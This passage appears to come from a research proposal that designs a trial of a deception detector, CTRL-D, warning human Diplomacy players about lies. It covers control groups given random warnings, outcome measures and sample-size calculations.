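The random warnings are needed because any warning could make a player more careful. If players did equally well with random and real warnings, the benefit would come from the interruption rather than the detector. Random warnings would also provide enough false alarms to study. CTRL-D would give each player only about one false alarm every five games, whereas the same number of random warnings would include about 12 false ones. Players would probably learn to ignore random warnings, so the researchers should also analyse the first few warnings separately. They should describe the warnings in the same words to both groups and tell players beforehand that some may be wrong.

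Each player should stay in one group for the whole game. Gu and colleagues changed the setting every turn, which works for suggestions about that turn's moves. But a player warned about Austria in one turn may still be suspicious three turns later, after the warnings have stopped.

The trial could use a bot like Peskov and colleagues' to collect labels from senders and receivers. Senders shouldn't know who gets warnings, or they might save their lies for the players without them. The researchers would compare three outcomes:

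- *Lies believed*: the share of messages labelled as lies that the receiver marked as true.
- *Honest offers refused*: the share of offers labelled as truthful for which the receiver did not order what the sender had asked. Players refuse offers for many reasons, so only the difference between groups matters.
- *Supply centres*: how many a player gains after a warning and has at the end.

The first outcome would need the fewest games. The average player receives about ten lies in a game and, judging by Peskov and colleagues' test games, believes eight of them. CTRL-D would flag about two of those eight. If the player heeded half of the warnings, the share of lies believed would fall from 80% to about 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, each group would need about this many lies:

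(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

Each group would receive about 23 lies per game, so the trial would need about 13 games if each lie were independent of the others. If lies told to the same player had a correlation of 0.1 in whether the player believed them, the trial would need about 24 games.

Supply centres are much harder to use as a measure. There are always 34 on the board, so giving warnings to everyone couldn't raise the average. The researchers would have to compare players within the same games, where one player's gain is often another's loss. Final scores also vary widely. If their standard deviation were five centres, detecting an average gain of one centre would take about 170 games. Changes in the turn after a warning might vary less, but they wouldn't reflect the harm from a damaged alliance, which may not appear for years of game time.

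In a second trial, researchers could tell everyone that some players have a detector. Comparing it with the first would show whether people lie less when they might be caught, or switch to lies that contain no proposal for CTRL-D to check.
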